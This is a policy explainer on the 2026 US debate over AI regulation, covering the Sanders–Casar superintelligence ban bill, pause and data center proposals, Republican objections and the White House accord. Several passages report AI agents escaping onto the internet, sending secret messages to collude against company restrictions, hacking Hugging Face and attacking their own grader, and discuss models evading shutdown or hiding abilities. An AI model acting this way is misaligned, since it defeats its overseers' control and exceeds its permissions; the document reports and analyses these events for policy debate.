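Thomas Massie, a departing Republican representative from Kentucky, said technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass those laws. This is a harsher version of the common complaint that rules favor large firms.

The objection fits some bills better than others. SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the kill switch bill apply their main requirements only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue, which gives start-ups a small advantage over OpenAI or Google. Warner's July bill had no revenue threshold and defined a frontier model as one that was highly capable at dangerous tasks or that someone "could" modify to become so. That definition addresses Newsom's complaint about small but dangerous models, but it might also cover a university laboratory that publishes a biology model.

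Waiting periods may be a bigger problem for small companies than paperwork. A developer with one product earns nothing from it during a 45-day review, while Google has income from its other businesses. Congress could reduce the harm by exempting minor updates or letting a review end early when a model shows no dangerous abilities. Neither change would address Massie's concern about influence. In September, Representatives Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, began forming a caucus to give small AI businesses a say in the rules, though that adds another industry group to the discussion.

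### The agenda for January 2027

Reuters reported three days after the election that Democrats planned to introduce bills on electricity costs, independent testing and liability in the new Congress. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, wants to combine proposals on data centers' power costs, water use and secrecy in one large bill. Lofgren, who opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and hopes to chair the House Science Committee, promised "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation."

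Trump cannot veto hearings. Committee chairs can compel executives to testify and hand over documents, and what they learn may improve later laws. In October, Lofgren and other senior House Democrats wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to ask about the companies' security and about AI tools that had acted in ways their designers did not intend. As members of the minority they could not compel answers, but from January they will be able to issue subpoenas.

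Democrats also have to settle which committee will write the rules. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan senator who also supports a pause, wants a bipartisan House-Senate committee modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946. Lieu has privately suggested a bipartisan select committee in the House. In the Senate, a new AI committee would take work from existing ones, especially the Commerce Committee, where Maria Cantwell is the senior Democrat and has her own demands for independent testing.

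A specialized committee would build expertise and spare companies from answering to a dozen committee chairs. The atomic energy committee is a mixed precedent. It had unusual power to write legislation, but it promoted nuclear energy as well as overseeing it, and by the time Congress abolished it in 1977, critics thought it had grown too close to the industry.

Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules, and overriding a veto would take 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. Hawley's support for testing helps, but Democrats would need many more Republicans. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters that Democrats could attach AI rules to one of the routine bills that Congress must pass each year. Trump would then have to accept the rules or reject, for example, the annual defense bill. Mills also thought a crisis could create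 enough support to overcome Trump's opposition, and that a law was much more likely than most people expected.

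## Democrats who would pause AI development or ban superintelligence

Bernie Sanders and a small group of Democrats argue that if companies cannot control their most advanced AI systems, Congress should stop them from building more. On September 3, 2026, Sanders announced a proposal to ban superintelligence outright. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek such a ban.

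Before turning to legislation, Sanders asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in August to keep their promises to stop, and warned that senators would act if they did not, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. His office listed the promises in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. In 2025, OpenAI said it would "halt further development" and Meta said it would "stop development" of technology they could no longer operate safely. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause or delay models that outpaced its safeguards. Under these promises, each company would judge for itself when that point had come.

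### The precautionary argument

A precautionary argument calls for action against a danger before anyone has proved that it is real. Sanders and his allies make theirs in four steps:

1. The people who build advanced AI say they may lose control of it.
2. Nobody yet has a reliable way to keep control.
3. Some of the possible harm, up to human extinction, would be permanent.
4. Developers should therefore stop until safeguards exist.

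There is good evidence for the first step. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that it was hard to imagine humans keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement," meaning AI that keeps improving itself without limits (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). Executives have reasons to exaggerate their products' power, but Sen. Bernie Sanders can also point to events. His office says more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found their own way onto the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Control clearly failed in that case, but an agent that gets onto the internet is still far from one that nobody can switch off.

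The second step is more disputed, because some insiders at the leading companies think the control problem is fixable. Today's methods work most of the time on today's models, but it is hard to test whether they would work on a system much more capable than its supervisors until someone has built one. For the third step, Sanders relies on Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two AI pioneers who have warned of extinction.

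Even if all three premises are true, it takes another assumption to reach the conclusion. Suppose a pause costs society C, a catastrophe would cost L, and the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from p to q. The pause is worthwhile if

(p − q) × L > C

If a pause cuts the risk of catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent, it is worthwhile only if the catastrophe would be more than 100 times as bad as the delay. Most people would rate extinction far worse than that. But if developers would face the same danger when they resumed two years later, the pause would gain little except time. Its supporters therefore need to explain what would make AI safer in the meantime. Delay can also do permanent harm, for example to a patient who dies before a better model helps find a cure.

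Sanders has acknowledged that the experts' fears may be misplaced, but says he "would rather be safe than sorry." He compares AI to a toy that injures children and a restaurant that makes its customers sick. In both cases the government steps in after someone is hurt, so they are weak support for acting before AI causes harm. Representative Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who wrote the superintelligence bill with him, makes a stronger comparison when he says advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck," because a food truck generally needs a permit before it serves anyone.

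### What each of them would stop

The idea of a pause came from outside Congress. Sanders recalls in *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear* that in 2023 more than 1,000 AI experts, including Elon Musk, asked laboratories to pause for at least six months. The laboratories carried on, and Musk launched xAI within months. The experts had asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The politicians who took up the idea in 2026 want a legally binding moratorium but differ over what it should cover.

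- **Sanders and Casar** would pause advanced AI development until a new regulator is ready, and ban superintelligence permanently.
- **Yassamin Ansari**, an Arizona representative, wants the same pause and ban at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day one," according to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*.
- **Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez**, who leads the data center bill in the House, is also among those pushing the superintelligence bill, according to Wilkins, although her office has avoided saying whether she supports a halt to AI.
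- **Elissa Slotkin**, a Michigan senator, wants an immediate pause on the most advanced models, on new data centers and on sales of powerful chips to China.

Slotkin's support matters because she is not from the party's left. She is a former CIA analyst who won her seat in 2024 as Trump carried Michigan, and she presents the pause as a matter of national security. She first called for it in an interview on December 6, reported the next day in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026). Her plan also includes an "AI Bill of Rights," according to *US Sen. Elissa Slotkin calls for moratorium on advanced AI projects* (McNamara, 2026).

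Sanders and Casar would give most of the new power to a government department, while Slotkin would begin with Congress. In a post the day she released her plan, Slotkin (2026) called her proposed joint committee "the first step" and said it should have full power to pass laws and oversee the industry. A committee can't pass laws by itself, so she presumably means it could write bills and send them to both houses.

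She and Sanders also differ on China. He has called for working with the Chinese government on AI safety, and she wants to deny Chinese companies the chips. A president could do both, but the chip ban might make the Chinese government less willing to cooperate.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, H.R. 10538 in the House, on September 23. It would ban superintelligence and pause "advanced" AI.

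Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence by two alternative tests. A system qualifies if it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or "undermining" the US government.

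The first test, which covers systems that "match" people across many tasks, sets a much lower bar than the usual meaning of superintelligence. Researchers usually call such a system artificial general intelligence, or AGI. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it might count as AGI. If he was right, the ban could cover a product already on sale. Sanders' press release that day described the target as systems that "surpass" human intelligence, a higher bar that might exclude current products.

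The sponsors' summary gives no such definition of advanced AI. Wilkins reports that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would define it, and that the threshold could change as the technology improved. By contrast, Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill sets a fixed threshold and requires Congress to approve a different definition, according to CongressDocket, a website that summarizes bills.

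The department would have Cabinet rank and an advisory board of outside experts. It would issue permits for work on advanced AI and monitor frontier models throughout their life cycle. Companies would have to give the department's secretary complete access to their digital systems and physical sites, including data centers.

Individuals who tried to evade the pause or the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and Wilkins adds that the bill could bar employees from the industry for ten years. The sponsors compare the prison terms to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons, although the main federal law on private atomic weapons is harsher, with a minimum of 25 years. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty," which usually means that the government dissolves a company or revokes its right to operate. That threat may not be credible, because a government would hesitate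 to dissolve Google, which runs email and cloud computing for much of the world, over one illegal training run. The daily fines in Lieu's kill switch bill are less severe and easier to impose.

The pause would end once the department was running and had established clear rules and a process for reviewing models. It could end before anyone had found a reliable way of controlling AI, so the bill is less strict on this point than the argument for it. A president could shorten the pause by rushing through weak rules or prolong it by delaying them.

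A pause of a year or more seems likely in any case. The Department of Homeland Security was operating within about four months of the November 2002 law that created it, but it took over 22 existing agencies. A Department of AI would have much less to take over, and federal agencies often need more than a year to write a major rule.

The ban on superintelligence has no end date. Casar describes its target as AI "too powerful to control," but the first test in the summary measures what an AI can do rather than whether people can control it. Even if researchers learned to control such systems, developing them would remain a crime until Congress changed the law. The precautionary argument supports waiting for safeguards, but a permanent ban needs a further reason. Sanders has offered one by arguing that the public should decide humanity's future instead of "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs."

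The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, coordinate with allies and use export controls. These measures would not bind other countries, and the pause on American companies would apply even if no other country joined.

### A company with a model to train

Suppose the bill became law just as a company was about to start training a successor to its best model.

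1. The company would have to wait, even if it had no plans to release the model, because the pause covers development. It could presumably keep selling its existing models, provided that none of them counted as superintelligence.
2. Once the secretary had defined advanced AI, the company would compare its plans with the threshold. It could go ahead with a model that fell below it.
3. Above the threshold, it would need a permit, and would have to open its systems and data centers to the department.
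4. The department would watch for dangerous abilities throughout the model's life. If the model learned to evade shutdown commands or launch cyberattacks without permission, the department would supervise the removal of those abilities.
5. If the model turned out to be superintelligent, the department would supervise its destruction.

If only the secretary could set the threshold for the first step, companies would not know what to stop until the Senate had confirmed someone to the job. Congress could solve this by writing a temporary threshold into the law.

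The fourth step may be beyond current science. Developers can train a model to refuse a dangerous request, but the model often keeps the ability to fulfill it, and a model that has learned to evade shutdown might learn to hide that ability. The fifth step works only while the company holds every copy of the model, so it would fail for open-weight models.

A developer also can't know exactly what a model will be able to do before training it, so a company that aimed for the strongest legal model might exceed the limit by accident. Because the penalties are for people who attempt to violate or circumvent the law, the company would probably lose its model after an honest mistake, but its staff wouldn't go to prison. The risk of losing an expensive model still gives a company a reason not to examine it too closely, which makes the department's own access important.

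How much work the permits would allow depends on how much AI counts as "advanced" but not "superintelligent." If the best models already match people across a broad range of tasks, almost no AI would fall between the two, and the permits would allow very little. Under a stricter definition of superintelligence, the bill would be much more like ordinary licensing.

### The "national emergency" of December 2

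In a Senate speech on December 2, 2026, Sanders called AI a "national emergency," but the speech changed no law. As Gioino (2026) explains in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, only the president can formally declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act, and no vote followed. Even a president's declaration only allows the use of powers that Congress has already granted in other laws, none of which was written to ban a kind of AI.

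Sanders was trying to persuade Congress to act on AI. In prepared remarks previewed in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026), he cited warnings about extinction from Hinton and Bengio, and about losing control of AI from industry figures including Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation. He said AI threatened millions of jobs, as well as privacy, democracy and children's emotional well-being. He told senators he was "increasingly terrified" of AI becoming smarter than people.

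One of Sanders's examples was weak. He suggested that November's outages in banking, air travel and email might be "the beginning of catastrophic breakdowns" in essential services, but the Trump administration said they were not major coordinated cyberattacks. The OpenAI incident was much better evidence for his case because it involved a company failing to control its own agents.

The Senate Commerce Committee has not acted on the bill since receiving it in September. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January, and Sanders plans to introduce it again. He is due to chair the Senate's health, education and labor committee, where he can hold hearings on AI and jobs, but the bill would probably return to the Commerce Committee. Abdul El-Sayed, the incoming Michigan senator, has backed similar proposals. Wilkins thought it was unclear whether more moderate Democrats would support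 the bill.

### Halting data centers

The proposals to stop data center construction have a wider range of motives, and these matter because they determine when a halt should end.

Sanders wants to slow AI itself and to have time to protect workers. In a speech at Stanford University, he said a construction moratorium would "slow down the revolution," according to his office's *'Slow this thing down'*. At a press conference with the leaders of the AFL-CIO, the United Auto Workers and two teachers' unions, he asked how the country could "throw millions of people out on the street" without a plan, Shapero reported in *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*. In the announcement from Sanders's office, Ocasio-Cortez argued that Congress has a moral obligation to stop the expansion until it can deal with "the existential harm AI poses to our society."

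Other supporters are more concerned with the places where companies build data centers. Summer Lee, a Democratic representative from the Pittsburgh area, wants to pause new ones because communities need safeguards as construction spreads, according to Deto (2026) in *Summer Lee wants a pause on new data centers*. Local opponents often complain about electricity bills, water use and the loss of land.

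A company could meet many of those local complaints by paying for its own power, using less water or choosing another site, but none of these steps would make its models safer. Ro Khanna, a progressive Democrat who represents Silicon Valley, appeared with Sanders at Stanford and shared Sanders's worries about the power of technology billionaires. But he rejected a complete moratorium and preferred standards for renewable energy and water efficiency, according to Digital Watch's *Stanford speech warns of AI tsunami*. Such standards would address concerns about resources but do little for someone who fears losing control of AI.

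To illustrate how much a construction halt might slow AI, suppose that new buildings let a company triple its computing power each year, and that better methods let it get three times as much out of the same computers. Together they give a ninefold improvement in a year. Without new buildings, the improvement is only threefold, so the company needs two years to improve ninefold. In this example, AI keeps improving at half the speed.

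The real effect could be larger, because the ban on upgrades in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would make it harder to fit existing data centers with better chips. It could also be smaller, because companies could shift some of their existing computers from serving customers to training, or build abroad unless export controls stopped them. A halt in one state, such as New York's, would mostly move construction elsewhere.

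David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who favors a pause, argues in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) that governments can stop AI, but that they would have to target a different part of the supply chain, the chips. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and developers can use them in any building in any country. Slotkin's plan comes closest to his, although its chip provisions are about sales to China.

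A pause on frontier models would also do less for workers than Sanders suggests, because employers could keep replacing people with existing models. Sanders has separately proposed that the government take a stake in AI companies and pay Americans $1,000 a year from it. That would help people who lose their jobs, but it would also give every voter a financial interest in the growth of companies he wants to restrain.

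### Objections and replies

Some critics, including Democrats, think a halt would let China take the lead. Bennett (2026) reports in *New York's AI data center pause sparks warnings* that Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, said "China wins" when New York paused data centers. Other objections would apply even if China stopped too.

A threshold that one official can change is hard to combine with 20-year prison sentences, because the Constitution requires criminal laws to give fair notice of what they forbid. The wording is also open to dispute, since it covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks. Supporters can reply that a fixed number, like the one in Biden's executive order, goes out of date. Congress has also let officials define crimes before. In 1991 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the attorney general temporarily ban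 new drugs, with criminal penalties, partly because Congress had limited how the attorney general could use that power. A bill that told the secretary what to measure and required public notice before a change would be more likely to survive in court.

Enforcement would be easiest at the start. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialized chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide from an inspector with access to data centers. As training became cheaper, the secretary could lower the threshold, but would then have to supervise start-ups and universities as well as a few large companies. Supporters can fairly answer that even an incomplete ban would delay superintelligence if it stopped the companies closest to building it.

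Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that usually opposes strict technology rules, called the bill "a profound mistake." In a statement from ITIF (2026), he said more capable AI could speed up medical and scientific discoveries and lower costs for families. Sanders accepts that AI could benefit humanity with proper oversight. Supporters of the bill can add that a pause on new frontier models would leave hospitals and laboratories with the tools they already have. That reply works for a short pause if the definition of superintelligence does not cover existing models. It is a much weaker defense of a permanent ban, which would give up whatever the most capable systems might discover, even if such systems later became safe.

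Supporters of regulation have most reason to worry about the department. Sanders objects to a few executives deciding humanity's future, yet his bill would let one secretary, advised but not bound by an expert board, decide which models companies could build and inspect every company that built them. That would create a greater risk of political misuse than Obama's inspectors would, and a president could also use the department's access to obtain dangerous technology for the government.

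The reply is that a secretary, unlike a company's chief executive, answers to elected officials, and that Congress can hold hearings, cut the department's budget, or impeach and remove the secretary. These remedies are slow to correct misuse of a technology that changes every few months. Congress could add quicker ones by letting companies appeal permit decisions promptly to a court, requiring the secretary to publish reasons for each decision, or giving the decisions to a bipartisan commission. Slotkin's joint committee could provide some of the supervision.

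## The Republican case against a pause on AI development

Republican leaders made most of their case against a pause over three days in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the AI industry to slow down. They were also responding to Bernie Sanders, who wanted much more than Amodei did.

### Amodei's call and the first replies

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12 that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because companies were using AI to build the next generation of AI. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to, and had tried to break into the system that was grading their performance. The damage was small,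 but Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once, offering desks, badges and laptops, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026), and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly did the same.
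2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify it.

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." He thought the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about controlling later ones. In a November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." He and the Republican leadership both oppose a development pause, but they disagree about whether the law should make companies go more slowly.

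Speaker Mike Johnson replied on CNN the day after the first essay. "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," he said, according to ChinaTechNews' *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026), a repost of a Fox News story. He wanted company leaders and politicians to meet privately and "sort this out." President Trump told reporters in Ireland the same day that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to stay ahead "because whoever wins AI wins."

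Amodei had not asked for a moratorium, and Johnson's interviewer had not asked about one. Murphy (2026), in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, described the question as one about regulation. Johnson gave a good reason to reject a policy that Sanders supports, but he did not say what he thought of the policies that most Democrats support.

### The race with China

The argument about China is the one that Republicans make most often. It runs as follows:

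1. A pause ordered by Congress would bind only American companies.
2. Chinese companies would carry on and overtake them.
3. The country with the best AI will have a military and economic advantage over the others.
4. A pause would therefore make Americans less safe.

Johnson said on September 15 that losing the lead in AI would have serious national security implications "for every American family," according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). Jodey Arrington, a Republican representative from Texas, defended the same view at a festival in Austin that month, saying "Zero risk means we lose," according to Foxhall and Dey's *U.S. should err on the side of AI innovation, U.S. Rep. says* (2026).

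The first premise is true of the pause that Sanders and Greg Casar propose, which would apply even if no other country joined, but not of a slowdown that both countries agreed to. Johnson left some room for such an agreement. He expected Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to discuss AI, and said they probably needed to "make commitments to one another," although he rejected an international agency to regulate it. Arrington has less faith in agreements, and called UN-style governance "disastrous" because he does not trust China.

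Trump's position is less clear. After Xi's visit, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Yet Amodei praised the White House for taking steps during the visit to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. China might refuse a wider agreement or cheat on it. But as long as the administration declines to seek one, the first premise holds partly because of its own policy.

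Chris Hyams, a former chief executive of the jobs website Indeed, disputed the second premise at the Austin festival. He said that much Chinese innovation builds on American models because the United States has far more computing power. He compared the two countries to a motorboat pulling a water skier, who slows down when the boat does.

His comparison weakens the premise without refuting it. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead and stop for six. If Chinese companies keep up their usual pace, the lead shrinks to three months. If they work at half speed because they have no new American models to learn from, it shrinks to six. The lead shrinks in both cases, and a long enough pause would eliminate it. The size of the real lead and the extent to which Chinese companies depend on American ones are questions of fact.

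The third premise depends on the winner being able to control what it has built, since an army gains nothing from a system that ignores its orders. Fortune reported that Trump has suggested winning would help deal with the risks. That argument has some merit, because the leading country can set standards and study the most advanced models first. But the leader also faces each new danger first, and a race leaves it less time to prepare. Someone who thinks control is the main difficulty can accept everything Johnson says about China and still worry more about the American laboratories.

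The argument is much weaker against testing or disclosure than against a halt. A company that publishes its safety plan loses almost no time to its Chinese rivals. Hyams pointed out that China tightly regulates the use of AI, so regulation alone doesn't seem to make a country lose the race. Arrington also accepted some caution. He said that "managing the risk responsibly" was right, and that favoring innovation should be the country's "initial posture."

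### Whether companies can slow down without an order

Johnson's second argument was that the companies should slow down if they want to, but that the government shouldn't decide for them. "They don't need the government to tell them to slow it down," he said on September 15. The reasoning is that the people who build AI understand its dangers better than Congress does and have shown that they will act on those dangers, so a legal order would add delay and error without making AI safer.

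The companies had given him some evidence. OpenAI had disclosed a two-week pause in training after the Hugging Face hack, according to Kahn (2026), and Anthropic had invited in its evaluators without waiting for a law. A company can also quickly reverse a voluntary decision that turns out to be a mistake, whereas Congress can take years to repeal a statute.

But each company is competing with the others. Joe Benton, who had left a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that many safety researchers felt their companies were "trapped in a race to build superintelligence." The companies could escape that race by slowing down together, as Johnson says they should, but that may be illegal. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products, which is why Amodei's second step might need government waivers.

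Amodei, whose call Johnson was answering, didn't think promises were enough even for his first step, since he asked governments to require other frontier companies to match it.

Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator from North Carolina, tried to combine the two approaches. He told Roll Call that the industry should "get a kind of Manhattan Project going" to work out how to regulate itself. Congress could then write some of the results into law, so that companies faced consequences for breaking them.

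### Whether existing law is enough

Trump went further than Johnson on September 14, posting that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. If hacking, fraud and making biological weapons are already crimes, and agencies can already act against companies that endanger national security, a new law might mostly add paperwork.

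The government has considerable power, as it showed in June 2026 when it used export controls against two Anthropic models. But criminal law is poorly suited to AI agents. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who break into computers knowingly or intentionally. If AI agents break into a company's systems against their developer's wishes, prosecutors may not be able to find a person who intended it. The company could sue for negligence, but only after the damage had been done.

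Trump's remark about a strong president amounts to an argument for presidential discretion. Broad powers let a president respond quickly to an unforeseen danger, but the next president inherits them, as critics of Biden's executive order warned.

Several Republican senators evidently think existing law is not enough. John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It builds on one that Thune and Klobuchar got through committee in the previous Congress, which would have made companies with the riskiest systems certify their own compliance with federal standards. Cruz said his committee was "working hard" on a possible session to amend and vote on AI legislation, but questioned whether the parties could agree. John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect a vote soon, partly because the Senate had other priorities. Several senators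 told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch, which took place three days after Amodei's essay.

### Whether the warnings are overstated

Johnson said on September 15 that the industry's fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated. Trump had told reporters in Ireland that unnamed "negative forces" were raising "things that won't happen." The next day he called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy," though Tillis rejected the word "hoax."

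The two claims need different evidence, because fears can be sincere and still exaggerated. There are reasonable grounds to suspect that these are exaggerated. Nobody has seen an AI system come close to causing human extinction. Critics had long dismissed such warnings as a way to hype the industry's products, and in September both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Some researchers also object that "rogue" is too human a word for what happened at Hugging Face. OpenAI said its agents had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal," which is alarming but far from a rebellion.

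There is little sign of the dishonesty that a hoax would require. Benton and Jacob Coxon gave up jobs at Anthropic over their concerns. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this isn't strong evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe, but such a warning would be an odd way to attract investors.

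If Johnson is right that the talk of extinction is overstated, the precautionary case for a pause is much weaker. There would still be a case for testing, because people who don't fear extinction can still want a company to check for the botnet that Amodei described.

### Markets and free speech

In June 2026, Senator Ted Cruz urged the country to lead in AI through free markets, free speech and economic freedom (Bolt, 2026, *Ted Cruz: AI Must Be Driven by Free Markets and Free Speech*). The economic argument is that nobody can know in advance which uses of AI will be valuable. Competing companies try many ideas and drop the failures, while a central authority tries few and is slow to admit mistakes. The free speech argument is that people use AI to find information and express themselves, so whoever controls the models gains some control over speech. Both arguments imply that government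 should mostly leave AI development alone.

Cruz put the economic half of the case into a bill, the SANDBOX Act, on September 10, 2025. That same day, a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee, which he chairs, discussed Trump's AI strategy in a hearing published as *AI've Got a Plan* (2026). The bill would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers from federal rules that hindered them, renewable for up to ten years in total, if they explained how they would manage the risks.

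This is a serious objection to a Department of Artificial Intelligence that decides which models companies may build. It applies less well to liability, because free markets have always relied on courts to make people pay for the damage they do. Disclosure also helps markets work, since customers can't choose the safer product if they don't know which one it is. And safety tests like those Obama proposed in 2023 don't have to affect political speech.

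The argument about speech also applies to the Trump administration. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met the government's standard of ideological neutrality. The order doesn't restrict what companies sell to other customers, but a buyer as large as the federal government can still influence their products.

### When a safety rule works like a halt

Democrats who favor testing often say they aren't asking anyone to stop development. Opponents answer that a rule can stop it without being called a pause. Kahn reported in August 2026 that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, had accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI." The DMV, or Department of Motor Vehicles, is the state office that issues driver's licenses, and many Americans associate it with long lines. Kahn replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

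Nuclear power is a better example for Sacks' side than the DMV. The United States never banned it, but power companies ordered no new reactors for about thirty years after the late 1970s. High costs and weak growth in electricity demand were major causes, but so was slow and unpredictable licensing. Officials have a reason to be slow, because the public will blame them if they approve a product that kills someone but will rarely notice the benefits of a product they held back. Liability can also stop an industry if no insurer will cover the risk, which is partly why Congress limited the damages for nuclear accidents in 1957.

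Whether an AI rule would have the same effect depends on its design. Suppose a company plans four models in a row, each with a 90-day review. If it can train the next model while officials review the last one, each release comes 90 days late, but the delays don't add up. If it has to wait for each model to pass before starting the next, the fourth comes out about a year late. Mark Warner's bills would work the first way, because they would require access before release but would not restrict training. The permits in the Sanders and Casar bill would be closer to the second. A rule that required companies to prove a model safe, without defining "safe," could delay a release for as long as any pause.

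Trump's own administration has bargained over how long a government review should last. A draft of the executive order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026 would have given the government 90 days with advanced models before release. Trump delayed signing it after industry and Sacks objected, according to a consultant quoted by the marketing news site PPC Land. In the final order, he asked for a month, as Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) noted. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google praised the order, Fortune (2026) reported. Warner also welcomed it, but complained that the administration was redoing work it had dismantled.

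The 30-day window weakens the claim that any testing before release amounts to a halt, since a Republican president asked for some testing. It supports the narrower claim that waiting periods are burdensome enough to argue over. When Cruz blocked Warner's AI Safety Board, he objected instead that the board would have too much power.

### The White House accord

Johnson wanted the companies to come to the White House, and they did on September 29. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

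The accord's title is misleading to anyone who has followed Sanders' bill. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed an executive order the same day replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in government use. So the accord has no special connection with AI that far exceeds human ability. Trump also asked Congress to put the new name into law. If Congress did, any ban on "superintelligence" would need very careful drafting.

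The companies promised "four layers of controls and auditing," consisting of internal controls, internal audits, external audits, and board scrutiny, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Mascellino (2026) called the agreement voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Kanchwala noted in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it created no legally binding rules. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution.

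On December 3 the White House added deadlines. The six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire their own outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls were due by January 31, 2027, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors should therefore be in place a month before the standards. They can start by learning how each company works, but they will have no agreed minimum to measure it against until the standards are ready.

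Trump's accord resembles the voluntary promises Biden collected in July 2023. Biden's list was more specific about the dangers companies should test for but did not include an outside audit. Under Trump's accord, an auditor who finds a serious problem can tell the board, but the government gets no power to act on the finding.

The accord's supporters also disagree about its purpose. Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, and Basu thought Sacks treated the job as done. Amodei called the accord only "a start." In November he proposed legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a managed pace for the whole frontier. The accord leaves room for both views because it mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely. Open Magazine reported that the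 White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

### Trump's tone by November

Trump's language softened after the accord. On October 4 he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force," under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* reports that on November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but also said "we oppose any form of robust regulation."

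Trump's position did change, but less than his earlier use of the word "hoax" suggests. The day before he used that word, he had told reporters in Ireland that "we can put guardrails." By November he was no longer dismissing the danger, and his administration had a task force and a set of deadlines, but he still opposed strict binding rules. A Democratic Congress that sends him a testing bill in 2027 should probably give more weight to the second half of his November 19 remarks than to the first.

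### Conservatives who want firmer limits

Other Republicans distrust the AI companies as much as Sanders does, though for partly different reasons. Josh Hawley of Missouri is the most active of them in Congress. He told Roll Call in September that the administration was already doing some informal testing of advanced models. He welcomed this but wanted "a little more process around it" so that the testing would continue. His bill with Richard Blumenthal would write such testing into law.

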